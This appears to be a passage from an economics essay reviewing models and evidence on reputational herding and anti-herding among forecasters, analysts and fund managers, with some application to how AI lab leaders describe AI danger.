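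The confidence an expert needs rises with reputation, as the odds used earlier for the 100 forecasters illustrate. An expert whom the market thinks 50% likely to be able gains 12 points from a success and loses 21 from a failure, so the risky advice is worth giving only if it has at least a 65% chance of working. At a reputation of 90%, a success adds less than 4 points and a failure removes about 12, so the expert needs 77%. At a reputation of 10%, 53% is enough. Lukyanov and Vlasova find this pattern whenever the damage from failure grows relative to the benefit of success as reputation rises. They also assume that clients follow famous experts more often, but this doesn't affect the threshold, because the chance of being followed multiplies the possible gain and loss equally.

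*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* concludes the opposite, that decision makers with a high reputation herd less. It argues that a good reputation makes them more confident in their private signals and protects them if the outcome is bad. The experts in Lukyanov and Vlasova's model have no such protection, because their fame makes a failure more surprising. Theory alone therefore does not determine whether a famous leader will be bolder or more cautious than an obscure one.

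### Caution as a way to hide

Zwiebel assumed the abrupt drop in pay without explaining it. An employer that can punish a bad year should also be able to reward a good one. If it did both equally, the manager would have no reason to avoid the better project. Stratton (2026), in *A Theory of Managerial Conservatism Arising From Private Information About Job Performance*, offers an explanation for middle managers, whose work outsiders can rarely judge.

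In this model, only the current employer sees how well a manager performs. After a bad year, the employer lowers its estimate of the manager's value and will no longer pay the old wage, so the manager must accept a cut or leave. After a good year, other employers offer no more than before because they have not seen the manager's performance, so the manager gets only the share of the gain he or she can bargain for. Suppose that share is 20% and a project is equally likely to raise or lower the manager's estimated value by $50,000. The manager stands to gain $10,000 or lose $50,000, an average loss of $20,000. If the project moved the estimate by only $10,000 either way, the average loss would be $4,000.

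Stratton's managers are neutral about risk in general but avoid anything that reveals their ability. They prefer bonds to shares, because skill matters less in choosing bonds, and they prefer shares that other managers have also chosen. They like projects with so many decision makers that nobody can assign credit or blame, and they leave existing programmes alone rather than start new ones. The firm therefore misses better projects now and does not learn which managers to trust with them later.

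Zwiebel's average manager conforms in order to be measured accurately, while Stratton's conforms to avoid being measured. In principle, an outsider could tell which theory is right by looking at how strongly a conformist's pay and standing respond to their performance relative to peers. The response should be strong if Zwiebel is right and weak if Stratton is.

*Motivation Under Monopsony* (Stratton, July 2026) shows that the same caution can arise when everybody can see performance but outside offers are rare. Workers far from dismissal then take nearly the right amount of risk but make too little effort, while those close to dismissal work hard and play safe. Hermalin and Weisbach report that most dismissals of chief executives for poor performance come in their first few years, so on Stratton's account new chief executives should be the most cautious. Lukyanov and Vlasova, by contrast,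 would expect the most senior to be the most cautious.

Stratton's July paper also casts some doubt on Zwiebel's claim that weak managers innovate. If an employer cannot cut wages and reviews performance only occasionally, a worker who expects to fall just below the required threshold may gamble on a risky project to reach it. An employer that watches continuously acts as soon as the worker's performance falls to the threshold, so nobody remains below it with time to gamble. Weak managers should therefore deviate from the industry standard mostly where employers seldom review performance.

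### A standard statement about danger

Neither Zwiebel nor Stratton wrote about forecasts, so applying their models to lab leaders takes some interpretation. The standard project would be the statement most of a leader's peers make, perhaps that the danger is substantial and careful companies can manage it. A leader would deviate by calling the danger imaginary, or by saying that every company, including the leader's own, should stop. The common shock would be an event that makes all the standard forecasts wrong at once, such as an unexpected jump or stall in AI capabilities. A leader who had made the standard statement could then point out that nobody in the industry had foreseen it.

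On this reading, Zwiebel's model predicts that lab leaders with unusually good or unusually bad judgement will depart from the industry's common position. Listeners would have trouble telling the two groups apart, and in the example above most of those who deviate are weak. A lone alarm or dismissal would then be poor evidence about the danger, even if some of the people with the best judgement were among the dissenters.

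Zwiebel's model fits AI leaders' statements imperfectly. Unlike a supermarket, which has sales even if no one else runs the same kind of store, a statement has no result until events confirm or refute it. Until then, there is no common shock to subtract, and the standard statement provides no more accurate a benchmark than any other. The model also requires a threat like dismissal, which some heads of AI companies may not face. It assumes, too, that leaders have some idea of how well they judge danger, which may be hard to learn for an event that has never happened.

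The industry is also small. An employer can subtract a common shock accurately only by averaging over many peers, because each peer's result also reflects that peer's own luck and ability. With four peers instead of a large industry, the spread of a measured result on the standard rises from 1 to about 1.2. The dismissal risk for the manager with ability 1 is then 21% on the standard and 23% on the innovation, so conforming hardly protects this manager. Scharfstein and Stein's mechanism needs only one peer, so it suits a handful of companies better.

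It is also unclear which statement is the cautious one. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, advice is safe if it never leads to a visible test. A call to halt AI development comes close to this, because if governments followed it, nobody would find out what the systems would have done. But in Zwiebel's terms, the same call is a bold deviation for the head of an AI company, because few competitors would join it.

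## Graham: which forecasters copy the leader, and what market data show

The models so far differ on who conforms and on whether a good reputation makes people more cautious or bolder. In *Herding among Investment Newsletters* (1999), the finance economist John Graham modelled an analyst who may copy a recommendation, then tested the model on data from investment newsletters.

In the test, the recommendation that newsletters might copy came from Value Line, a firm that ranks shares every week. Value Line has operated since at least the 1960s, and analysts and traders use its rankings, according to *Anomalous Returns in a Neural Network Equity-Ranking Predictor* (2008). Many newsletter readers could therefore tell whether their newsletter agreed with Value Line.

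### Four predictions

Graham's model implies that analysts are likely to herd if they have a high reputation or low ability, or if strong public information contradicts their private signal. Herding is also common when analysts' informative signals are correlated. The figures below illustrate the reasoning with the earlier two-manager example and are not Graham's. Able analysts are right 80% of the time and unable ones 50%, and half of all analysts are able unless stated otherwise.

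An analyst with a high reputation has more status and pay to protect, which is how Sornette's *Critical Market Crashes* summarises Graham's reasoning. The earlier calculation gave both managers the same reputation, but most newsletters are less famous than Value Line. Let r be the market's estimate of the chance that the follower is able, and R its estimate for the leader. If their signals conflict, they cannot both be able. Removing those pairs from the count gives the reputation that an honest dissenter can expect:

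r × (1 − R) / (1 − r × R)

If the leader's reputation is 90%, dissent lowers a follower's expected reputation from 20% to 2%, from 50% to 9%, or from 80% to 29%, which are losses of 18, 41 and 51 points. A follower who starts at 95% falls only to 66%, a loss of about 30 points, because the market is more likely to think the leader was at fault. So for a given leader, the loss from dissent grows with the follower's own reputation only up to a point.

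An analyst's ability is the quality of their evidence, while their reputation is what others believe about that quality. Suppose the market is equally likely to rise or fall, and the leader is right 65% of the time. When a follower whose independent signals are right 55% of the time disagrees with the leader, the leader is right in 60% of cases. If the follower's signals are right 80% of the time, the leader is right in only 32% of their disagreements. A weak analyst therefore has good reason to copy the leader even without caring about reputation, as Ben did in the restaurant queue. Evidence that weak analysts herd is consistent with both informational cascades and reputational herding. Evidence that highly regarded analysts herd favors reputational herding, because a good reputation gives nobody a reason to copy in a pure cascade.

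Public information works in a similar way. Suppose public evidence puts the chance of a rising market at 80%, and an analyst's private signal points to a fall. The signal lowers the analyst's estimate only to 68%, so predicting a rise is still the better bet. An able analyst would get a contrary signal 32% of the time and an unable one 50%, so the signal also lowers the probability that the analyst is able from 50% to 39%. Reporting the signal would reveal this lower probability to the market. If the leader also predicts a rise, the analyst's estimate of a rise returns to 80%.

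Correlated signals matter because, as Scharfstein and Stein argued, when a forecaster makes the same error as the leader, both may be able people who had the same bad luck.

### The newsletter test

Graham found that a newsletter analyst was likely to herd on Value Line's recommendation if the analyst's reputation was high, ability was low, or signals were highly correlated. These are three of the four predictions. Graham's summary of the results does not include the fourth, which concerns public information.

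Many newsletters probably had little private information to suppress. Graham and Harvey's *Market Timing Ability and Volatility Implied in Investment Newsletters' Asset Allocation Recommendations* examines the advice 237 newsletters gave between 1980 and 1992 on how to divide money between shares and cash. Only a few appeared to earn more than a buy-and-hold portfolio of equal risk.

*Anomalous Returns in a Neural Network Equity-Ranking Predictor* raises the possibility that the link with reputation also runs the other way, so that a high reputation is partly an effect of herding. A newsletter might have gained a good name by echoing a respected firm during the firm's good years. The correlation result may also include some spurious herding, since analysts with similar evidence often give the same advice.

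Jaffe and Mahoney (1998), in *The performance of investment newsletters*, found little, if any, herding in the shares recommended by newsletters that the Hulbert Financial Digest followed. Their sample covers 1980 to 1996, according to the investment research site CXO Advisory. The newsletters tended to recommend shares that had recently done well, which alone might have made their choices overlap.

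The two findings are compatible, because Jaffe and Mahoney looked for dependence across newsletters, while Graham asked which newsletters followed one leader. Suppose that a fifth of newsletters copy Value Line on half of their yes-or-no calls and toss a coin on the rest, and that the other newsletters never copy. The calls of any two copiers then have a correlation of 0.25. But only about 4% of pairs consist of two copiers, so the average correlation is 0.01, which a general test would struggle to detect. Jaffe and Mahoney's result is better evidence against widespread copying than against Graham's claim about a few kinds of analyst.

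### Fund managers who stand out

How dissent affects careers is easier to see among fund managers, because databases record both their results and their jobs. In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, Chevalier and Ellison (1999) followed 453 people who were in sole charge of a growth fund or a growth-and-income fund at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They counted as terminated any manager who lost the fund and by the next year was running less money or had vanished from the records. In an average year, 15.5% of managers were terminated. Some may have left by choice, but only four of the 98 who vanished were over 60, so few had retired.

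A manager of average age, about 44, who did ten percentage points worse than the average manager was about 7 percentage points more likely to lose the job. For a manager ten years younger, the increase was 14 points. Holmström's model predicts this difference, since one bad year changes employers' estimate of a manager's ability more when they have seen fewer years of results.

For managers under 45, each point by which they trailed the market also added about 1.7 points to the chance of termination, while each point by which they beat it removed only 0.3. A gamble equally likely to gain or lose five points against the market would therefore have raised a young manager's risk by about 3.5 points on average. This is a milder version of the asymmetry Zwiebel had assumed, in which pay drops abruptly at a cutoff. *A Peer-based Model of Fat-tailed Outcomes* (2013) repeats a similar complaint from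 the trade: a manager who breaks even while the herd loses gets little credit, but one who breaks even while the herd does well gets fired.

Chevalier and Ellison then asked whether managers were more likely to lose their jobs if their funds differed from others, regardless of results. They measured how far each fund departed from similar funds in its industry mix, the risk specific to its holdings, and its exposure to the overall market. The table gives their estimates, in percentage points, of how much a manager's termination risk rises when a fund's departure is one standard deviation larger.

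| Kind of boldness | Age 35, trailing the market | Age 35, beating the market | Age 45, trailing the market | Age 45, beating the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of industries | +4.5 | +2.0 | +2.7 | +0.4 |
| Fund-specific risk | +5.5 | +1.0 | +2.0 | −2.2 |
| Exposure to the market | +3.2 | −1.6 | −0.3 | −1.9 |

Only the estimates of 4.5, 5.5 and 2.7 are statistically significant, and all three are for managers who trailed the market. So the data support the claim that failing alone is worse than failing with others. They don't establish that young managers also suffer for succeeding alone, although two of the three relevant estimates are consistent with it.

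The penalty need not reflect a judgement about skill. Fund companies sell a style of investing, and customers who bought a growth fund may be annoyed to find something else in it. Jeff Vinik's Magellan fund at Fidelity beat 80% of growth funds in 1995 while concentrating on technology shares. Vinik moved into cash and bonds in 1996, trailed the market by six points, and left. The New York Times, which Chevalier and Ellison quote, attributed his departure to "how he did it" rather than to the underperformance. Companies may also dismiss managers to please investors. Chevalier and Ellison estimated that replacing a manager after a bad year may roughly halve the resulting outflow of money. A company that does this is responding to the public's opinion of the manager, and may not itself believe in stock-picking skill at all.

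Managers' behavior was consistent with these incentives. Those ten years younger than average were 11% to 12% closer to the norm on each measure of boldness. But age, fund size, fund type and the year together explained only 8% to 10% of the differences in boldness.

### Analysts early in their careers

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found a similar penalty among analysts who forecast company profits. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, even after allowing for accuracy, over bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus. This is closer to Scharfstein and Stein's mechanism than the fund evidence is, because analysts, unlike fund managers, have not promised customers an investment style.

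The inexperienced analysts stayed nearer the consensus. They were also less likely to forecast early and revised their forecasts more often, as people would if they were waiting to see what others said. Chevalier and Ellison mention Owen Lamont's similar finding that macroeconomic forecasters between 1971 and 1989 moved further from the consensus as they aged.

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, sorted earnings forecasts into bold ones and herding ones. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a larger brokerage, and less likely if they covered many industries. The bold forecasts were also more accurate. Jiang and Verardo (2018), in *Does Herding Behavior Reveal Skill?*, found that mutual funds that followed other institutions' trades earned over 2% a year less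 than funds that traded against them. The gap was larger among managers with stronger career concerns. Both results are consistent with Graham's prediction that people of low ability copy more.

### Does a good reputation encourage copying?

*A Peer-based Model of Fat-tailed Outcomes* compares Graham's finding that more reputable newsletters herd more with Hong and colleagues' finding that inexperienced analysts, whom the paper treats as less reputable, also herd more. However, inexperience is not the same as a poor reputation. Employers may think highly of a new analyst without being sure of that opinion, and they may be quite certain that a veteran is mediocre.

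Holmström's formula separates how high the evaluator's opinion is from how firmly the evaluator holds it. In the earlier case, the first year's result moved the employer's estimate by half of any surprise, but the eleventh year's result moves it by only a twelfth. A veteran can therefore disagree with everybody and lose little even if the forecast fails. Among analysts with equal experience, though, one with a higher reputation may have a better-paid position to lose. Graham's result and the career studies could then both be right, since Graham's result concerns the level of the evaluator's opinion and the career studies concern its firmness. The two also interact. In the earlier example, the market is nearly certain about a follower with a 95% reputation, so that follower loses less by dissenting than one with an 80% reputation.

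Experienced analysts also tend to be more able, because weak analysts tend to leave the profession. Some of their boldness may therefore come from better information, as Graham's model would predict. Separating these effects would require measures of reputation, ability and experience for the same analysts.

The newsletter writers Graham studied could follow one famous firm, whereas the career studies measure distance from an average, which has no reputation. A newsletter writer must keep subscribers, while an analyst or fund manager must also satisfy an employer, who can fire them over a single forecast. Jaffe and Mahoney found that newsletters with poor past performance were more likely to go out of business, but a newsletter could suffer that penalty for bad results whether or not it followed the herd.

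A change of employer is a partial test, because analysts keep their experience but have to prove themselves to new people. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports strong herding in analysts' forecasts after such a move, with no significant overall effect on accuracy. The herding fits the idea that uncertainty about an analyst encourages conformity, but the paper suggests a simpler explanation, that analysts are responding to an unfamiliar workplace.

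*On the relation between forecast precision and trading profitability of financial analysts* (2013) offers another reason why highly regarded analysts sometimes cluster and sometimes stand apart. In its model, a closer correlation with everyone else's combined signal raises an analyst's profits if the analyst's own signal is accurate enough, and lowers them otherwise. Because the rewards are trading profits, the model does not show what an analyst would do to impress an evaluator.

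Like Graham's reputable newsletters, heads of AI companies have a valuable position to protect, and like the young analysts, they have little or no record as forecasters of catastrophe. If the findings from these separate studies carry over, both conditions would predict conformity, though the career studies, like Zwiebel's model, depend on a threat of dismissal.

### Copying or exaggerating

Bikhchandani and Sharma describe most studies of herding as measures of clustering and name only two, including Graham's, that test a theory about who copies. The usual measure counts how many more funds buy or sell the same share in a quarter than would if they all traded independently. For 341 managers of pension and other tax-exempt funds in the late 1980s, the excess was 2.7 funds in every 100. For nearly all mutual funds between 1975 and 1994, it was 3.4. Professional investors as a group therefore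 trade only a little more alike than they would by chance, and some of that excess comes from reacting to the same news.

Earnings forecasts cluster much more. Guedj and Bouchaud's *Experts' earning forecasts* examined forecasts for American, European and Japanese companies from 1987 to 2004. Analysts agreed with one another five to ten times more than with the actual result, and their year-ahead forecasts were about as accurate as predicting no change. Guedj and Bouchaud attribute the agreement to herding. But even analysts who never read one another would make similar forecasts and all be wrong if nobody could have foreseen a recession or a factory fire.

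Ivo Welch's *Herding among Security Analysts* (2000) comes closer to observing influence because it follows buy and sell recommendations in the order analysts made them. One analyst's change of recommendation affected the next two analysts' recommendations, and the effect was stronger if the change predicted short-run returns well, so they were probably responding to real information. Analysts also moved towards the prevailing consensus, but no more strongly when it later proved right. Welch concluded that this move towards the consensus fits models in which analysts copy others based on little or no information.

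Eric Zitzewitz reached the opposite conclusion about earnings forecasts, finding that analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus. His *Measuring Herding and Exaggeration by Equity Analysts and Other Opinion Sellers* compares how far a forecast is from the consensus with how far the eventual result is from it. Suppose the consensus for a company's profit is $1.00 a share and an analyst says $1.10. If analysts report their best estimates, the results in many such cases should average $1.10. An average of $1.20 would mean that they had reported only half of their real disagreement with the consensus, which is herding. An average of $1.05 would mean that they had doubled it, which is exaggeration. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) explains how both can happen, since concern for reputation pulls forecasts towards the consensus while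 competition for attention pushes them away from it.

Welch studied recommendations and Zitzewitz studied profit forecasts, which may account for some of the disagreement. A recommendation is a choice among a few categories, so an analyst who mostly agrees with the consensus will often give the same one, whereas a profit forecast can differ from the consensus by a cent.

### When a test finds herding that is not there

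Clements (2018), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, showed that common tests can find herding among forecasters who pay no attention to one another. Clements counts as herding any move towards or away from the consensus that makes a forecast less accurate. The tests are regressions that check whether the consensus could have helped predict a forecaster's error. If it could, the researcher concludes that the forecaster gave other people's views the wrong weight.

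Noise can look like deliberate exaggeration. Clements uses the term for any difference between forecasts that does not reflect useful private information. If the analysts who said $1.10 had never seen the consensus, and their ten-cent difference from it was on average half real evidence and half honest error, the results would average $1.05, just as if they had deliberately doubled their disagreement. Clements wrote about forecasts of the whole economy, but the same problem could affect a finding of exaggeration among company analysts.

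Noise in this sense has many ordinary sources. Forecasters may use different statistical models or hold different beliefs about the long-run rate of inflation. Some may shade their forecasts upwards because they think it worse to predict too little inflation than too much. Others may not have updated since the last data release, so even an old consensus reflects news they have missed. By contrast, private evidence that forecasters weigh correctly does not trigger the tests, provided they can observe past values of what they are forecasting. Clements doubts that economic forecasters have much private evidence, so differences among their forecasts are especially likely to be noise.

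Clements applied the tests to US forecasts of inflation and output growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters for 1981 to 2013 and found little evidence of concerted herding. The survey publishes individual forecasts without names, so evaluators cannot reward or punish particular forecasters, which weakens this result as evidence against reputational herding. Marinovic and colleagues discuss comparing anonymous surveys with named ones, which would test for reputational motives more directly. If people forecast differently when they are named, noise alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

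In all these settings, forecasts can be checked against outcomes within months or a few years, because companies publish quarterly profits, funds report their returns, and governments release inflation and output figures. Chevalier and Ellison needed fund returns to separate the penalty for boldness from the penalty for failure, and Zitzewitz needed published profits to tell exaggeration from herding. Neither calculation is possible for a forecast of catastrophe that may never be checked against an outcome.

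## The opposing view: reputation can push forecasters apart

Zitzewitz found that analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus, the opposite of what a theory of copying predicts. Reputation may still be their motive. Economists call it "anti-herding" when people move away from their peers, or exaggerate a difference, to look able. Several models derive this behavior from the same career concerns that lead manager B to copy manager A in Scharfstein and Stein's example.

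### Forecasters who know they are able

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, manager B knows no more about B's own ability than the market does, so a conflict with manager A lowers B's opinion of that ability as well as the market's. A manager with good private reasons for self-confidence would be more inclined to blame A. *Herding over the career* (Avery and Chevalier, 1999) models managers with varying amounts of this private knowledge, who herd if they have none and anti-herd if they have enough.

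Ottaviani and Sørensen calculated in their 2000 comment how much is enough. In addition to a signal about the investment, each manager gets a private hint about his or her own ability. A manager with a promising hint puts the chance of being able at u, which is higher than the average, θ. Suppose that A has invested and that B has a promising hint but a bad signal. If able managers always get the same signal, the formula used earlier for a follower and a better-known leader also gives the reputation B can expect from an honest dissent that the market correctly understands:

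u × (1 − θ) / (1 − u × θ)

If B always copies, B's reputation stays at θ. Dissent is therefore better when this expression is larger than θ, which happens when

u > θ / (1 − θ(1 − θ))

With an average ability of 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67. A manager who sees a 60% chance that they are able would expect a reputation of 0.43 after dissenting, so they do better to copy. A manager who sees an 80% chance would expect 0.67, so they dissent.

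If able managers' signals are independent, a conflict with A says less against B, and the threshold falls to

θ / (1 − θ(1 − θ)(1 − 4p(1 − p)))

where p is the chance that an able manager's signal is right. When p is 80%, the last bracket is 0.36 and the threshold is 0.55. A manager whose estimate is between 0.55 and 0.67 will therefore copy only if able people tend to make the same mistakes. Here the correlation that Scharfstein and Stein thought essential to herding really is essential.

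The table applies both formulas to other averages, with p at 80%.

| Share of managers who are able | Threshold if able managers' signals coincide | Threshold if signals are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.93 |

In a profession that everyone respects, B must be almost certain of being able before dissent is worthwhile, because the market assumes that A is able too.

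Above the threshold, some managers still act against their own judgment. Suppose that half of managers have a promising hint about their ability and put their chance of being able at 80%, the other half put theirs at 20%, and able managers all receive the same signal. If only promising managers ever contradicted A, doing so would look so impressive that the others would start doing it too. The same kind of counting gives an equilibrium in which about 15% of unpromising managers with a contrary signal dissent, although they think A is 60% likely to be right. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that contradicting a predecessor one believes is as inefficient as copying.

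A lone forecaster's prediction about an unlikely event can also be more informative when forecasters know their own ability. In the earlier example, where everyone gave a disaster a 10% chance, forecasters who didn't know their ability would never predict it, whatever their private signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that when forecasters know whether they are able, their predictions always convey some information. An able forecaster with a signal of disaster puts the chance at only 31% but predicts it anyway, because a correct warning brings a reputation of 0.77 and a false alarm still leaves 0.45. Forecasters who know they are unable imitate able ones by predicting disaster about a quarter of the time. A warning therefore raises a listener's estimate from 10% to about 21%.

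Ottaviani and Sørensen credit Trueman (1994), *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior*, with the idea that self-knowledge makes people differentiate themselves. But the paper's main results are about conformity. Trueman's analysts stay closer to prior expectations than their information justifies, and they issue forecasts similar to those of earlier analysts.

Prendergast and Stole (1996) isolated the motive to exaggerate. People with precise evidence move further from the shared expectation than people with weak evidence, so distance from the consensus is a sign of good information. Managers who want to look well informed therefore go further than their evidence supports. In the model, the market never sees the outcome, and the same manager makes a series of decisions about an unchanging problem. Young managers exaggerate, but older ones become reluctant to change course because a large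 change would suggest that their earlier decisions were wrong.

The career studies found the reverse, with young analysts and fund managers staying closer to the norm. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) say this better fits Avery and Chevalier's account, in which older people have learned how able they are and young people have not. But if older forecasters dissent because they know they are good, their bold forecasts should be accurate. Marinovic and colleagues report that Lamont found older forecasters' more extreme predictions were less accurate, and that Ehrbeck and Waldmann found forecasters who made larger revisions also made larger errors. Some of this boldness may come from overconfidence, or from having less fear of dismissal after a long record.

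### When only the best forecast wins attention

The public often remembers which forecaster was most accurate but not how close the others were. The Wall Street Journal, for example, typically rewards the most accurate forecaster in its twice-yearly survey with an article. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of such a contest, a very large number of forecasters compete for a prize, and those who get the outcome exactly right share it. A forecaster's expected winnings depend on the chance of being right divided by the number of rivals who would be right too.

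Suppose everyone expects economic growth of 3%, with a standard deviation of one point. Each economist also has private evidence with a typical error of one point, and Fay's points to 5%. Because the two sources are equally reliable, Fay's honest forecast is 4%. If Fay says 4.2% instead and the other economists are honest, the chance of being exactly right falls by only 4%, because Fay's probability curve is nearly flat around its peak at 4%. But the number of rivals who would share the prize falls by 20%, because most of them forecast close to 3%.

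Fay's best reply to honest rivals is actually to say 5% and ignore the shared expectation altogether. When the rivals exaggerate too, the crowd around 3% thins out and there is less to gain by moving away from it. In equilibrium, the weight each forecaster puts on private evidence is

(√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / (2ν)

where τ is the precision of the private evidence (one divided by its variance) and ν is the precision of the shared expectation. An honest forecaster would use τ / (τ + ν). In the example the weights are 0.62 and 0.5, so Fay says 4.24%.

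A listener who knows the rules can undo this exaggeration. Fay's forecast is 1.24 points above the shared expectation, and dividing by 0.62 recovers the two-point difference in Fay's evidence. A contest therefore misleads people who take forecasts at face value, but it doesn't destroy information. But it can create disagreement even when the private evidence is worthless. In that case, honest forecasters would all say 3%, while contestants' forecasts would vary as widely as growth itself might, so wide disagreement among people competing for attention does not show that any of them knows much.

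Marinovic and colleagues worked out how competition and reputation, which pull forecasts in opposite directions, balance. By their formulas, Fay forecasts an honest 4% when reputation has a weight of exactly 20%. Fay exaggerates if the weight is lower and is too cautious if it is higher. As the weight approaches 50%, Fay's forecast approaches 3% and stops conveying private evidence.

They then estimated the model from 1,318 forecasts of American economic growth that Business Week published between 1972 and 2004. Forecasters gave their private evidence a weight of 0.27, twice the honest weight of 0.13. The estimated weight on reputation was 0.5%, which is not statistically different from zero. Because the weights depend on the units of measurement, even a small weight on reputation can have a noticeable effect. With the estimated precisions, a weight of 1.3% would have made forecasters honest,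 and with no concern for reputation they would have given their evidence a weight of about 0.32. The point estimates are therefore consistent with reputation pulling forecasters somewhat towards the consensus, while competition pushes them away more strongly.

The authors list several weaknesses. The model treats each year as independent and forecasters' reputations as fixed. It assumes that all forecasters start with the same beliefs, so honest differences of opinion may look like exaggeration. Overconfident forecasters, who overrate their own evidence, would produce the same data even if they gave no thought to a prize. Marinovic and colleagues also found that forecasts in an anonymous survey were more dispersed than those in a survey with names. We would expect the opposite if forecasters exaggerated to win publicity, but the two surveys had different panels and, according to people in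 the industry, many forecasters send the same numbers to both.

### Why an expert can convey direction but not strength

Now suppose Fay has no rivals and wants only a reputation for good evidence. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the market infers the evidence behind a forecast and compares that evidence with the outcome. The closer the two are, the better the forecaster looks.

If the market expects honesty and Fay says 4%, it will infer that Fay's evidence pointed to 5%. But Fay expects growth of 4%, so expects the evidence to look a full point too high. Fay would rather the market thought the evidence had pointed to 4%, which it will if Fay says 3.5%. A market that anticipates this will read 3.5% as evidence for 5%, so Fay will then say 3.25%. The code breaks down, as it did earlier for experts who toned down strong signals.

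Forecasts still reveal the direction of the evidence because Fay, who thinks growth will probably be above 3%, would lose by pretending to have evidence that it will be below. The market can therefore believe "above" or "below". Given the precisions in the example, a listener should expect growth of 3.56% after "above" and 2.44% after "below". An economist whose evidence points to 3.1% also says "above", as Fay does, so forecasts like these cluster without anyone copying anyone else.

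The same argument applies to probabilities. Suppose that the public gives a catastrophe a 50% chance and that experts' private estimates range evenly from 25% to 75%. Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Professional Advice* shows, in the two-state version of its model, that at these odds experts can credibly communicate only whether their estimates are above or below 50%. A listener should therefore treat any stated estimate below 50% as 37.5%, the average for that group. It makes no difference whether the speaker says "25%" or "45%", because if experts gained more by saying one of those numbers, they would always say it.

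The meaning of a number also depends on what the audience already believes. A forecast of 25% would worry people who expected 5% and reassure people who expected 60%. For an event that the public thinks unlikely, the earlier limit of one third implies that a forecast doesn't even show whether the forecaster's evidence is worrying or reassuring. One expert's 10% and another's 25% would then reveal nothing about what either has seen, including whether the second expert has more worrying evidence.

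This conclusion assumes that speakers care about looking well informed and do not know their own ability. As the disaster example showed, speakers who know their own ability can make some credible warnings. If there is no limit to how strong evidence can be, as in the growth example, speakers can also credibly convey which way their evidence points, however confident the public is. Caring about accuracy may help too, if the speaker does not care too much about reputation.

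The evaluator can also remove the problem by promising in advance to judge forecasters only by how close their forecasts come to the outcome. Fay would then do best to say 4%. Without that promise, a clever evaluator who knows the outcome would rather judge how good Fay's evidence was, which creates the problem. The cruder rule produces better forecasts, but it only works if there is an outcome to compare them with.

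### A laboratory test

Researchers who use market data cannot see forecasters' private evidence. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) avoided this problem in *Looking into Crystal Balls* by supplying the evidence themselves. In their experiment at Bocconi University, 94 participants each played either a reporter or an evaluator for 64 rounds.

In each round the computer drew a ball from one of two equally likely urns. The ball had a coloured shell and a hidden core, each blue or orange. The core represented the true state of the world, and the shell was the reporter's evidence. In the informative urn, the shell always matched the core, while in the other the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's. Before seeing the shell, the reporter chose either to report its colour honestly or to say "blue" whatever the colour. The evaluator then saw the report and the core and estimated the chance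 that the ball had come from the informative urn. Reporters earned more when this estimate was higher, and evaluators earned more when it was accurate.

In some rounds six balls in ten had a blue core, and in others eight in ten did. A reporter who saw an orange shell would put the chance of an orange core at 67% in the first case and 43% in the second. Theory therefore predicts that with six blue cores in ten, reporters could either be honest or always say "blue", and that with eight, they will always hide an orange shell. The table shows what happened after participants had gained experience with each set of odds. The "justified" estimates are what an evaluator would conclude by applying Bayes' rule, knowing how often reporters were honest.

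| | Six blue cores in ten | Eight blue cores in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Honest plans | 49% | 37% |
| Average estimate after a correct "blue" | 54% | 56% |
| Justified estimate after a correct "blue" | 57% | 55% |
| Average estimate after a wrong "blue" | 35% | 30% |
| Justified estimate after a wrong "blue" | 40% | 44% |

As predicted, reporters were more honest when the outcome was more uncertain. In an earlier version of the paper, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2018) emphasised two results that standard theory had not predicted. One was that over a third of plans were honest even with eight blue cores, when honesty did not pay. Much of this honesty came from about 30% of reporters, who were mostly honest at both odds, perhaps because they disliked lying. Another 41% mostly hid orange shells at both odds, and only 15% switched between honesty and concealment as the theory predicts.

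Evaluators also unexpectedly overreacted to accuracy. With eight blue cores, reporters said "blue" so often that a wrong "blue" was only weak evidence of a bad urn. The correct estimate was 44%, but evaluators gave 30%. They behaved as if accurate reporters were honest and inaccurate ones were not. This mistake made concealment less profitable, but it was still the better choice.

Meloso and colleagues also replaced the evaluators with computers. When the computer treated every report as honest, honest reporting rose from 49% to about 66% with six blue cores, but did not rise with eight, where reporters still gained by concealing. When the computer started with no assumption about reporters' honesty and learned from experience, reporters behaved much as they did with human evaluators. Trust therefore makes honest reporting more rewarding, but reporters who have not yet earned trust may never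 start reporting honestly.

The experiment supports the claim that people who want to look well informed hide evidence for an unlikely outcome, even without a peer to copy. With eight blue cores, the orange core is like a catastrophe that the public thinks is 20% likely, and reporters planned to hide the warning 63% of the time. But these reporters had no information about which urn they had and no rivals to beat, so the experiment does not test whether self-knowledge or competition drives forecasters apart.

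### Observations that would separate the theories

Copying is the better explanation when a forecaster's statement moves towards an earlier speaker's even though the earlier statement contained nothing new. The limit on conveying strength explains more when forecasters who have not heard one another cluster at a few round positions but differ more finely in their private notes. That limit gives no reason to expect the order of speakers to matter, unless an earlier speaker reveals real evidence.

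If the self-knowledge theory is right, forecasters should begin to dissent as they receive private feedback on their accuracy, before the public has seen it, and some of the least able should dissent too. Marinovic and colleagues cite a study by Clarke and Subramanian in which the boldest forecasters had unusually good or unusually bad records, while those with average records stayed close to the consensus. This fits the theory, but it also fits Zwiebel's model, in which dissenters are not trying to signal anything.

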